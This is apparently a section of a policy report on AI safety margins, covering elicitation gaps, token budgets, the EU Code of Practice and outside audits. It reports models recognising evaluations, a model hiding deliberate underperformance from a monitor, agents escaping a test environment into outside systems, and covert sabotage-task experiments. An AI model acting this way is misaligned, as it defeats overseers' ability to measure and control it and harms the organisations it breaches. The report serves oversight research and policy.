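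Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software, partly because models perceived images poorly. A factor of 7 for software is therefore weak evidence of how close a model is to a danger that depends on other skills. The factor for such a danger could also fall quickly if a developer fixed the weak skill.

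### Uncertain human times

The human times are another weak point, since most of the longer tasks have no measured time. METR replies that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors in individual times hardly change the doubling time. Its post on limitations calls the long-run trend more important than the exact horizon of any one model.

That is a good defence of the trend, but a safety factor depends on the horizon of a particular model. If experts estimated all the long tasks at twice their true length, a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours may have a true horizon of about 5. The choice of average also affects the factor. Using the arithmetic mean would raise METR's human times by about 25%, which would lower a factor of 7.4 to about 5.9 if the 20-hour level stayed the same.

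Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal ratios of hours represent equal steps in difficulty. They reanalysed results from 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, which predicted unseen results better than METR's approach did. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of 10. Outside that range, the relation between task length and difficulty was close to the one METR assumes. The problem therefore affects comparisons with older models more than the step from 2.7 to 20 hours, but few tasks are long enough to test whether the relation holds beyond that.

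### From hours to danger

The numerator is the least certain part of the calculation. METR points out in its post on limitations that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. A model that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

METR describes a way to link time horizons to faster research. Researchers would record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves when they do a task of a given length with a given model. They could get these times from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools, then calculate the speedup. With data for several models, they could estimate the horizon at which research would become ten times as fast, and replace the 20-hour judgement with a threshold that others could check. Rogue replication would need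 different evidence, because it depends on how well an AI system copes with people trying to stop it, and METR's tasks include no such people.

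## Experiments on how much capability tests miss

The safety factors calculated from METR's time horizons are only as accurate as the horizons themselves. If a model can handle tasks three times as long as its measured horizon, its true safety factor is a third of the calculated one. Researchers can estimate this error by testing the same model twice, once in the usual way and once with better tools, further training or more time to compute. The difference between the two results is called the elicitation gap.

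### Gains expressed as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, choosing the best of many answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. The techniques help on different benchmarks, so the researchers converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

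In one example, about 200 times as much training compute raised a maths score by 20 percentage points, while a better way of checking the model's solutions raised it by 8. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the better checking had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic set its sixfold buffer in the same year, and a single one of these techniques could have used up most or all of that buffer, at least for the skill it improved.

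Davidson and colleagues relied only on published results, whose authors may have picked benchmarks on which their techniques did well. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training compute improves most abilities. A huge gain may only mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. One of their estimates for a maths benchmark was 1.2 million, and they considered some of these figures implausibly high. They also suspected that gains don't multiply, so two techniques with gains of 5 and 10 would probably give less than 50 together.

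At the 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 equals about 5.4 months of progress. If time horizons double every 7 months, METR's long-run figure, that makes the horizon about 1.7 times as long. A safety factor in hours would then be divided by about 1.7 rather than 5, so a factor of 8 would fall to about 4.7.

Many of these techniques are now standard in models and their tests, so the 2023 figures are weak evidence of what a current test misses. More recent experiments have focused on computing time and on deliberately training models for harm.

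### Letting a model work for longer

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task to keep costs down. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with more tokens. Until late 2025 the limit rarely affected results, because most models got stuck early and a larger budget only added cost.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to study how much capability tests miss when they limit the tokens a model can use. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on AISI's hacking tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

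Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so 100 million tokens might bring it to 35%. A developer with a 20% alert threshold would find the model well below it with 2 million tokens and well above it with 50 million.

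AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizon, the length of hacking task they complete 80% of the time, first with 2.5 million tokens and then with 50 million. For one recent model, the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of 6. At the current frontier, it rose from about 2 hours to 14, a factor of 7.

The gap is this large because models need more computation for longer tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks largely determine the time horizon. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

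The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the change, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. The latest models also solved almost all of the longest tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so it is hard to tell where their ability ends.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested skills beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much more inference compute than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right.

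| Benchmark | Usual limit → tested limit (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
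| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap, so their figures can't be added. The gains in software are small partly because the usual limits were already generous. In medicine, by contrast, using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference, but a few extra answers helped a lot.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. This is realistic for hacking, where success is easy to check. But someone who receives 12 plans for a laboratory experiment can't easily tell which is right, and trying them all may take months. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether it was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. A correction based on hacking tests may therefore be too large for biology.

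### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can train it further, including to remove its refusals, and OpenAI can't withdraw it. By testing the released version, OpenAI would therefore have learned little about what malicious users might get the model to do.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing an open-weight model, tried to make a copy of it as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which barely affected its abilities. They then trained one version on biology with web browsing and another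 on 264 hacking exercises.

The training raised biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of written questions, the released version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert score of about 20%. An evaluator who treated the zero as the model's true capability would have calculated an infinite safety factor. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

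The hacking version hardly improved. The change in its score on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, such as choosing the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them.

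The retrained gpt-oss was compared with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. It scored below o3 on every internal test but one, where it led by one point. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training.

This is the closest thing in AI to a load test of an aircraft wing. Before release, OpenAI deliberately pushed the model towards the worst conditions it expected. Like Boeing's test of the 787, the test ended without a failure. But aviation rules fix the load a wing must withstand, whereas OpenAI chose the attacker's budget itself. No rule required it to try, for example, 1.5 times the largest budget a real attacker might have.

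The study also left several things unbounded:

- **Better attackers:** Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and used simple tools. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology material out of the original training data, and they did not test what restoring it would do.
- **Later methods:** Attackers can keep the weights for years and apply techniques that nobody had in 2025.
- **Distance to the threshold:** If gpt-oss is below o3 and o3 is below High, the realized factor is above 1, but it could be 1.1 or 10.
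- **Real harm:** Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in causing harm.

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, at least one rival open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The retrained version was generally the strongest, but OpenAI did not retrain the rivals, so this comparison probably exaggerates its lead. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small improvements could add up to a dangerous level of capability over a series of releases.

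### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The 96% figure mainly makes the model's good behaviour in alignment evaluations less reassuring. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to act, so the figure is not evidence that the model's hacking or biology scores are too low.

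Anthropic's own figure is lower, with signs of test awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the model's suspicion of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

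Without that estimate, the possible correction covers a wide range. If suspecting a test doesn't change a model's behaviour, the correction factor is 1. At the other extreme, suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use. If it suspects a share s of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 − s times the real rate, so the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − s). That is about 1.8 for a share of 43% and 25 for 96%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 fits this extreme case, but the share of transcripts in which it suspects a test is not enough to rule it out.

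The corresponding problem for a capability test is that a model may deliberately underperform. GPT-6 Astra mostly hid its underperformance from OpenAI's monitor when instructed to. In its August risk report, Anthropic considered strong covert capabilities unlikely, but listed the possibility that they were stronger than it believed as a limitation of its analysis.

If a model fails tests deliberately, retraining it as OpenAI did gpt-oss might help reveal its capability, because that training rewards correct answers regardless of why the model failed earlier. Allowing it more tokens would not help, since it can fail deliberately however many it has.

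### How late an alarm may sound

A model can pass a danger threshold before testers detect it. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) calculate how likely this is and how long the delay might be. They put all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10. The tests have a sensitivity r at each level, which is higher when testers are more likely to detect an ability at that level. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects an ability. They assume no false alarms, so the estimate never exceeds the model's true level.

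If the threshold is at level T and the model is really at level y, the chance that the testers miss the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to y

When the sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance of a miss is e^(−r × (y − T)). The chance shrinks as the model moves further past the threshold, because more of the tests can catch it.

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, with the threshold at level 5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. When a model is one level past the threshold, the more sensitive tests miss the crossing 14% of the time and the less sensitive ones miss it 61% of the time. If models advance one level per period, then among the crossings that testers notice, the average delay is 0.5 periods with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 with the less sensitive ones.

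The chance of missing the crossing altogether depends heavily on the tests above the threshold. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests, that chance rises from just under 10% to about 40% for the weaker set. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested range, the chance is over 80% for both sets.

The formula can also indicate how large a buffer should be. For a 95% chance that the alarm sounds before the model reaches the danger threshold, the alert threshold must be 3 ÷ r levels below it, because e^(−3) is about 5%. That is 1.5 levels for the better tests and 6 for the weaker ones. If each level is a doubling of the time horizon, the required safety factor is about 2.8 (2^1.5) for the better tests and 64 (2^6) for the weaker ones. A developer that ignores the quality of its tests could easily choose a required factor that is far too small.

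These numbers are illustrations, and real dangers don't lie on a single scale. Nobody knows how sensitive current tests are, although retesting with a larger budget gives some idea of what the first test missed. The calculation is also too optimistic if it treats the tests as independent when they share a weakness. A tight token limit or a model that underperforms on purpose can make all of them miss the same capability.

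### Correcting a safety factor

Suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and a model's measured horizon is 5 hours, so its realized factor is 8. If the test missed so much that the true horizon is three times as long, the model can handle 15-hour tasks:

- corrected factor = 40 ÷ (5 × 3) = 8 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7
- margin of safety (required factor 4) = 2.7 ÷ 4 − 1 ≈ −0.33

The model passed before the correction, with a margin of 1, and now it fails. Other corrections would give different results:

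| Correction | Where it comes from | Corrected factor | Margin of safety (required factor 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test misses nothing | 8 | 1 |
| 1.7 | A fivefold compute-equivalent gain, converted to hours | 4.7 | 0.17 |
| 3 | The example above | 2.7 | −0.33 |
| 7 | AISI's rise from 2 to 14 hours | 1.1 | −0.71 |

Each correction is specific to one test. The factor of 7 applies to a hacking test with 2.5 million tokens per task, so a developer that already allows 50 million shouldn't apply it again. Multiplying separate factors for tools, training and computing time, as toxicologists do, could overstate how much capability the tests miss, because these factors probably overlap. For example, a model with better tools may need fewer tokens.

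A correction measured on one model may also be wrong for the next. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that larger models often benefit more from the techniques they surveyed. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the larger budget added 11.7 points in maths on average, but the spread between models was 11.0 points. Wallace and colleagues found that extra computing time improved gpt-oss only a little. Months later, AISI found that it improved newer models a lot.

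Judging by AISI's figures, a correction can quickly go out of date. AISI had estimated that time horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months when models can use 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month doubling time also holds for those models, the doubling time with the larger budget is about 2.9 months, and the ratio between the two horizons grows by a factor of about 2.9 a year. A correction of 3 for this year's best model would then need to be nearly 9 for next year's.

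AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so the change isn't uniform. Reusing an old correction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring again, and it is especially risky if the gap is growing.

Measuring the gap again for each model need not be expensive. AISI's attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of its 71 narrow hacking tasks would cost roughly $3,600. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of success against budget instead of a single score, so that readers can see whether it has levelled off. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, even the corrected safety factor is too high.

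## The EU Code of Practice: a safety margin required without a number

A test that misses part of a model's ability makes the model's safety factor look larger than it is. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to allow for such gaps in testing by including a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

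The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

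### From risk tiers to a margin

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the chapter set out how a signatory decides whether to go ahead with a model:

1. For each risk, it defines tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why this is a sound way to judge.
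3. It applies these criteria to the model, "incorporating a safety margin".
4. It develops, releases or uses the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must first add safeguards or restrict the model, and then assess the risks again.

The Code's main list of risks covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a signatory may use criteria other than tiers if tiers are unsuitable.

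The unreached tier ensures there is always a next level to measure against, but that level can be any distance away. If a model has a time horizon of 9 hours, the next tier could be at 10 hours or at 100. The realized factor would be 1.1 in the first case and 11 in the second, and both would satisfy the rule. A signatory must settle its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and it may well have seen the test results by then. It can change the framework later if it records how and why.

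Measure 4.1 sets two conditions for the margin. It must "be appropriate for the systemic risk", and it must take into account three kinds of doubt:

| Doubt | The Code's example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| About the source of the risk | The model improves after the assessment | The load rises |
| About the assessment | Testers fail to elicit the model's full ability | The load was higher than measured |
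| About the safeguards | Users get round them or switch them off | More of the danger gets through |

A developer can allow for the first two by acting at a lower level of capability, but it needs a separate allowance for failing safeguards. Suppose a developer believes that its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, but it really stops 95%. Five in a hundred then get through instead of one, so the developer would have to show that the risk is still acceptable when five times as many get through.

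The list doesn't explicitly mention uncertainty about where danger begins, which was the larger of the two uncertainties in the worked example with a 40-hour threshold. A signatory could count it among the "limitations" of a risk assessment, but could also read the text more narrowly.

Measure 4.1 gives no ratio, probability or unit for the margin. Whether anyone can calculate a numerical margin depends partly on how the signatory estimates the risk, because Measure 3.4 allows estimates in words as well as numbers. If a developer estimates a 0.1% chance of a given harm and accepts up to 1%, the safety factor is 10. If it rates the risk "moderate" and would stop at "critical", the margin is the difference between two labels and has no numerical value.

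### What the AI Office receives

By the time it releases a model, each signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the AI Office agrees that the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but the signatory must still send an interim version by release that justifies the decision to release the model.

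Under Measure 7.2, that justification must include "details of the safety margins incorporated". The signatory must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which may be the more useful requirement. For example, a developer might write that its justification fails if the model completes eight-hour hacking tasks half the time. Anyone with the report and a later test result could then check whether the model had reached that level. If it had, the developer would have to update the report.

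The report must contain much of what a reviewer needs to check the measurement as well:

- all test results that bear on the risks, with an account of how the testers elicited and scored them
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited
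- a general description of how the developer plans to improve its models over the next six months

For a developer's most capable models, an update is generally due at least every six months.

The public sees less, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only "as necessary". The AI Office is therefore the outsider that could compare a required margin with a realized one. Airline passengers also had to trust a regulator over the A380's wing, but they knew that the requirement was 1.5 and that the wing had broken at about 1.45, while a reader of a Model Report summary may know neither the required margin nor the realized one.

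### Binding duties behind a voluntary code

Companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but they must still comply with the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Article doesn't mention a safety margin. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it some other way.

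If a developer left out the margin, the Commission would presumably have to argue that the developer had failed to assess or reduce its risks properly, using the missing margin as evidence. A case against a margin that was too small would be harder to make, because the Commission would first have to establish what size was appropriate.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office's main powers are to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), according to Martino Lena's opinion article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is €600 million for a company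 with a turnover of €20 billion. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

Article 92 matters most for checking a margin, because it lets the AI Office measure a model itself instead of relying on the developer's scores. The office could repeat a set of hacking tests with a larger token budget to see how much of the claimed margin remains. At the prices AISI reported, this would cost a few thousand dollars.

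Staff are scarcer than computing time. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the Code applies to 5 to 15 companies, the unit has between two and seven people per company. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

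The AI Office also has no power to make developers wait for its approval, unlike aviation regulators, which must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. A developer can release a model once it has sent its report.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was asking about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

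Since then, much of the attention has gone to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. The AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

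In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of these accounts mentions a question about the size of a safety margin, though a question about changed risk assessments could easily lead to one. If an incident shows that a safeguard was weaker than its developer believed, the margin that relied on it was too small.

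Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree over whether it covers incidents during testing. This disagreement affects the safety margin because the Code asks signatories to apply it during development. If the Act doesn't cover models inside the company, the duty behind that part of the Code would be much weaker.

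At a July meeting with signatories to the Code, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could supplement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could eventually show how often earlier margins had been large enough, much as decades of flying supported the factor of 1.5.

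### Could a signatory fail its own margin?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the Code. Their public frameworks contain various promises about distance from danger or the strength of safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the Code.

| Framework | Operative words | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
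| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels | A model reaches a critical level without an earlier alert |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No stated level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A "strong argument" about catastrophic risk, recommended for the whole industry | No argument at all, or one that readers consider weak |
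| METR's template | Margins "appropriate for each systemic risk" | The company ignores one of the Code's three doubts |

Google DeepMind's wording is the easiest to check, because an alert either came before the critical level or didn't. But any gap counts as "marginally earlier", even one that a week of further training would close. OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording describes a judgement the company makes itself.

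When the Commission published the Code, which requires a safety margin, Anthropic's policy still required models to be "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The company dropped that public commitment seven months later, in February 2026.

These documents may be incomplete, since a signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework but can publish a shorter one. In a later version of the template that also covers California's law, METR (2025) reads the Code as requiring the framework to describe how a company will analyse risks and decide whether they are acceptable. On that reading, the margin belongs in the framework, and the AI Office should already have each signatory's description of it.

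### Putting a number into the template

METR's template repeats the Code's list of uncertainties almost word for word and gives no size for the safety margin, but it sets numbers for some of its tiers. A model reaches the AI research tier if it can complete, with 50% reliability, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least 8 hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. The cyber tier also uses 8 hours and 50% reliability. METR lets developers choose other tiers and warns that there is no clear way to infer real-world harm from benchmark scores.

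With a tier in hours, a company could calculate the capability part of the margin. The figures below are rough and only illustrate the method:

- Missed ability: suppose that better elicitation would triple the measured time horizon, a factor of 3.
- Later improvement: by Anthropic's estimates, six months of post-training gains equal just under two months of overall progress. If time horizons double every 7 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.2.
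- Required factor: 3 × 1.2 = 3.6
- Alert threshold: 8 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 2.2 hours

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a measured horizon of 2.7 hours, although on a broader set of tasks than the template is meant to cover. Its realized factor against an 8-hour tier is 8 ÷ 2.7, or about 3. With a required factor of 3.6, its margin of safety is 3 ÷ 3.6 − 1, or about −0.2. Without a required factor, the model is well below the tier, but nobody can say whether its margin is "appropriate".

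A reader could dispute the 3 and the 1.2 separately, as environmental groups dispute the uncertainty factors for pesticides. The company would still need a different number for its safeguards.

In February 2026, six months after METR published the template, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. A company using the template would then have had to replace the tier with a higher one, and could have chosen how far away to put it.

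### Halfway to an expert

Raman and colleagues suggested a threshold for downloadable models at about halfway to human expert level. It would give developers a limit set by someone else, which is very useful because a developer could fail to meet it.

A strict halfway rule might have prevented OpenAI from releasing the gpt-oss weights. On one set of biology questions, the version retrained for misuse beat the expert score of about 20%. The limit, halfway from zero to that score, would have been about 10%, so the model would have failed on that test. On another test the model still did worse than experts, so the verdict might have been different. The rule would have to specify which tests count and whether a model must stay below the limit on all of them.

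It would also have to say where "halfway" starts. If people without any training already score 10% on the biology questions, the point halfway between them and the experts is 15%, not the 10% found by starting from zero. The choice of expert also matters, because an expert at the 80th percentile, OpenAI's usual yardstick, scores higher than an average one.

A fixed halfway point doesn't adjust for the uncertainties the Code lists. The limit is the same whether testers give a model a few minutes or several days, although longer testing leaves much less ability undiscovered. The limit also comes late for the strongest closed models. GPT-6 Astra already exceeds expert-based thresholds on some biology tests, so a halfway limit on release would block it. The limit would be more practical as a signal for when to add safeguards.

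### Buffers like those of banks

Bank regulation offers another way to set a number. Under the international Basel rules, a bank's highest-quality capital must be at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk. It also needs a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. A bank that falls to 6% is still above the minimum, but it must keep part of its profits instead of paying them out as dividends and bonuses. The share it must keep rises as its capital gets closer to 4.5%.

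A comparable rule for AI could have a danger threshold of 40 hours and a required factor of 4:

| Time horizon | Realized factor | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 hours | Over 4 | Ordinary testing |
| 10 to 20 hours | 4 to 2 | Report to the AI Office and test more often |
| 20 to 40 hours | 2 to 1 | Release only to vetted users, limit further training |
| 40 hours or more | 1 or less | No release without safeguards that meet their own required level |

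The levels and consequences here are invented, but gradual consequences have an advantage when nobody knows the right number. If all the consequences depend on a single threshold, a developer just above it has a strong reason to question the test or move the threshold. With several steps, a small error in the measurement or the required factor matters less.

Bank regulators can also raise a further buffer when lending grows unusually fast. An AI regulator could do something similar by fixing the warning time instead of the ratio. Six months would be a natural choice, because signatories already have to update their main reports that often, and because Measure 4.2 applies when risks will "soon" be unacceptable without saying how soon that is. The required factor would then follow from how fast time horizons double:

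- every 7 months: 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8
- every 4 months: 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8
- every 2 months: 2^(6/2) = 8

These factors cover only how much a developer's best models improve during those six months. Abilities that testing missed and uncertainty about the danger threshold would require additional margin.

Banking also provides a warning, because a capital ratio depends on risk weights, many of which large banks may calculate with their own models. A bank with €7 billion in capital and €100 billion in risk-weighted assets under the standard method has a ratio of 7%. If its own model lowers the risk-weighted total to €70 billion, the ratio rises to 10% without any new capital. Regulators found that banks' models gave quite different weights to similar assets, so the Basel rules now prevent a bank's total from falling below 72.5% of the standard figure. In this example, that limits the ratio to about 9.7%.

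For AI, the choice of test can make an even larger difference. AISI found that a larger token budget raised its result from 2 to 14 hours. Against a 40-hour threshold, that would cut the realized factor from 20 to 2.9, so a developer free to choose its own budget could meet a required factor of 4 by using the smaller one. The AI Office would therefore have to standardize the test before the factor. Otherwise it would repeat the problem of 1920s aircraft design, which had a safety factor but no agreed load to apply it to.

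### Reasons to leave the size open

The drafters had good reasons not to write a number into the Code. It covers risks as different as manipulation and biological weapons, and no single scale measures both. A factor of 4 in hours might be generous for one risk but meaningless for another. A legally backed number that, like Anthropic's sixfold buffer, nobody can verify might also lead companies to produce precise-looking calculations that prove little.

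Setting a number can also lead to manipulation, as the US Department of Energy expected it would among its contractors. A number that suits today's tests may be wrong in a year. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", so the requirement can become stricter without a new Code.

Martino Lena considers it too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology moves this fast. She would instead have the AI Office keep a public list of where developers make judgement calls, and require developers to disclose each decision. One of her examples is OpenAI's choice to count refusals as correct answers in its biology tests. OpenAI disclosed this choice, but she points out that the system card does not distinguish it from a purely technical step. Developers make the same kind of judgement when they choose the size of a safety margin.

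These are good arguments against one number for everyone, but they don't justify letting a developer omit a number. A company that can't defend a factor of 4 may still be able to say that it allows for a threefold error in elicitation, and explain why. If it states that margin before testing, the results can show that it failed to meet it.

The AI Office may not need a new Code to ask for this. Signatories must already give it "details of the safety margins", and it can demand further documents under Article 91. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil-society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The AI Office could verify a stated allowance for missed ability more easily than the word "appropriate", because it could repeat the test with better elicitation and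 see whether the allowance was large enough.

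## Outside audits of developers' safety claims

The AI Office has only begun to ask developers for their private evidence, but METR has already seen some of it by agreement with the companies. In its early reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR mostly judged whether the company's arguments were sound. By late 2026, it was also independently measuring one of the quantities in Anthropic's policy.

### Three weeks with a sabotage report

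In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report examined whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR could read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review took three weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

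Anthropic said four of the five redactions protected intellectual property and the fifth protected public safety. METR accepted all five, although it thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

Some of Anthropic's private answers changed METR's assessment. In one experiment, the model had to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed problems.

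METR gave separate ratings to Anthropic's reasoning and to its own agreement with each main claim:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |
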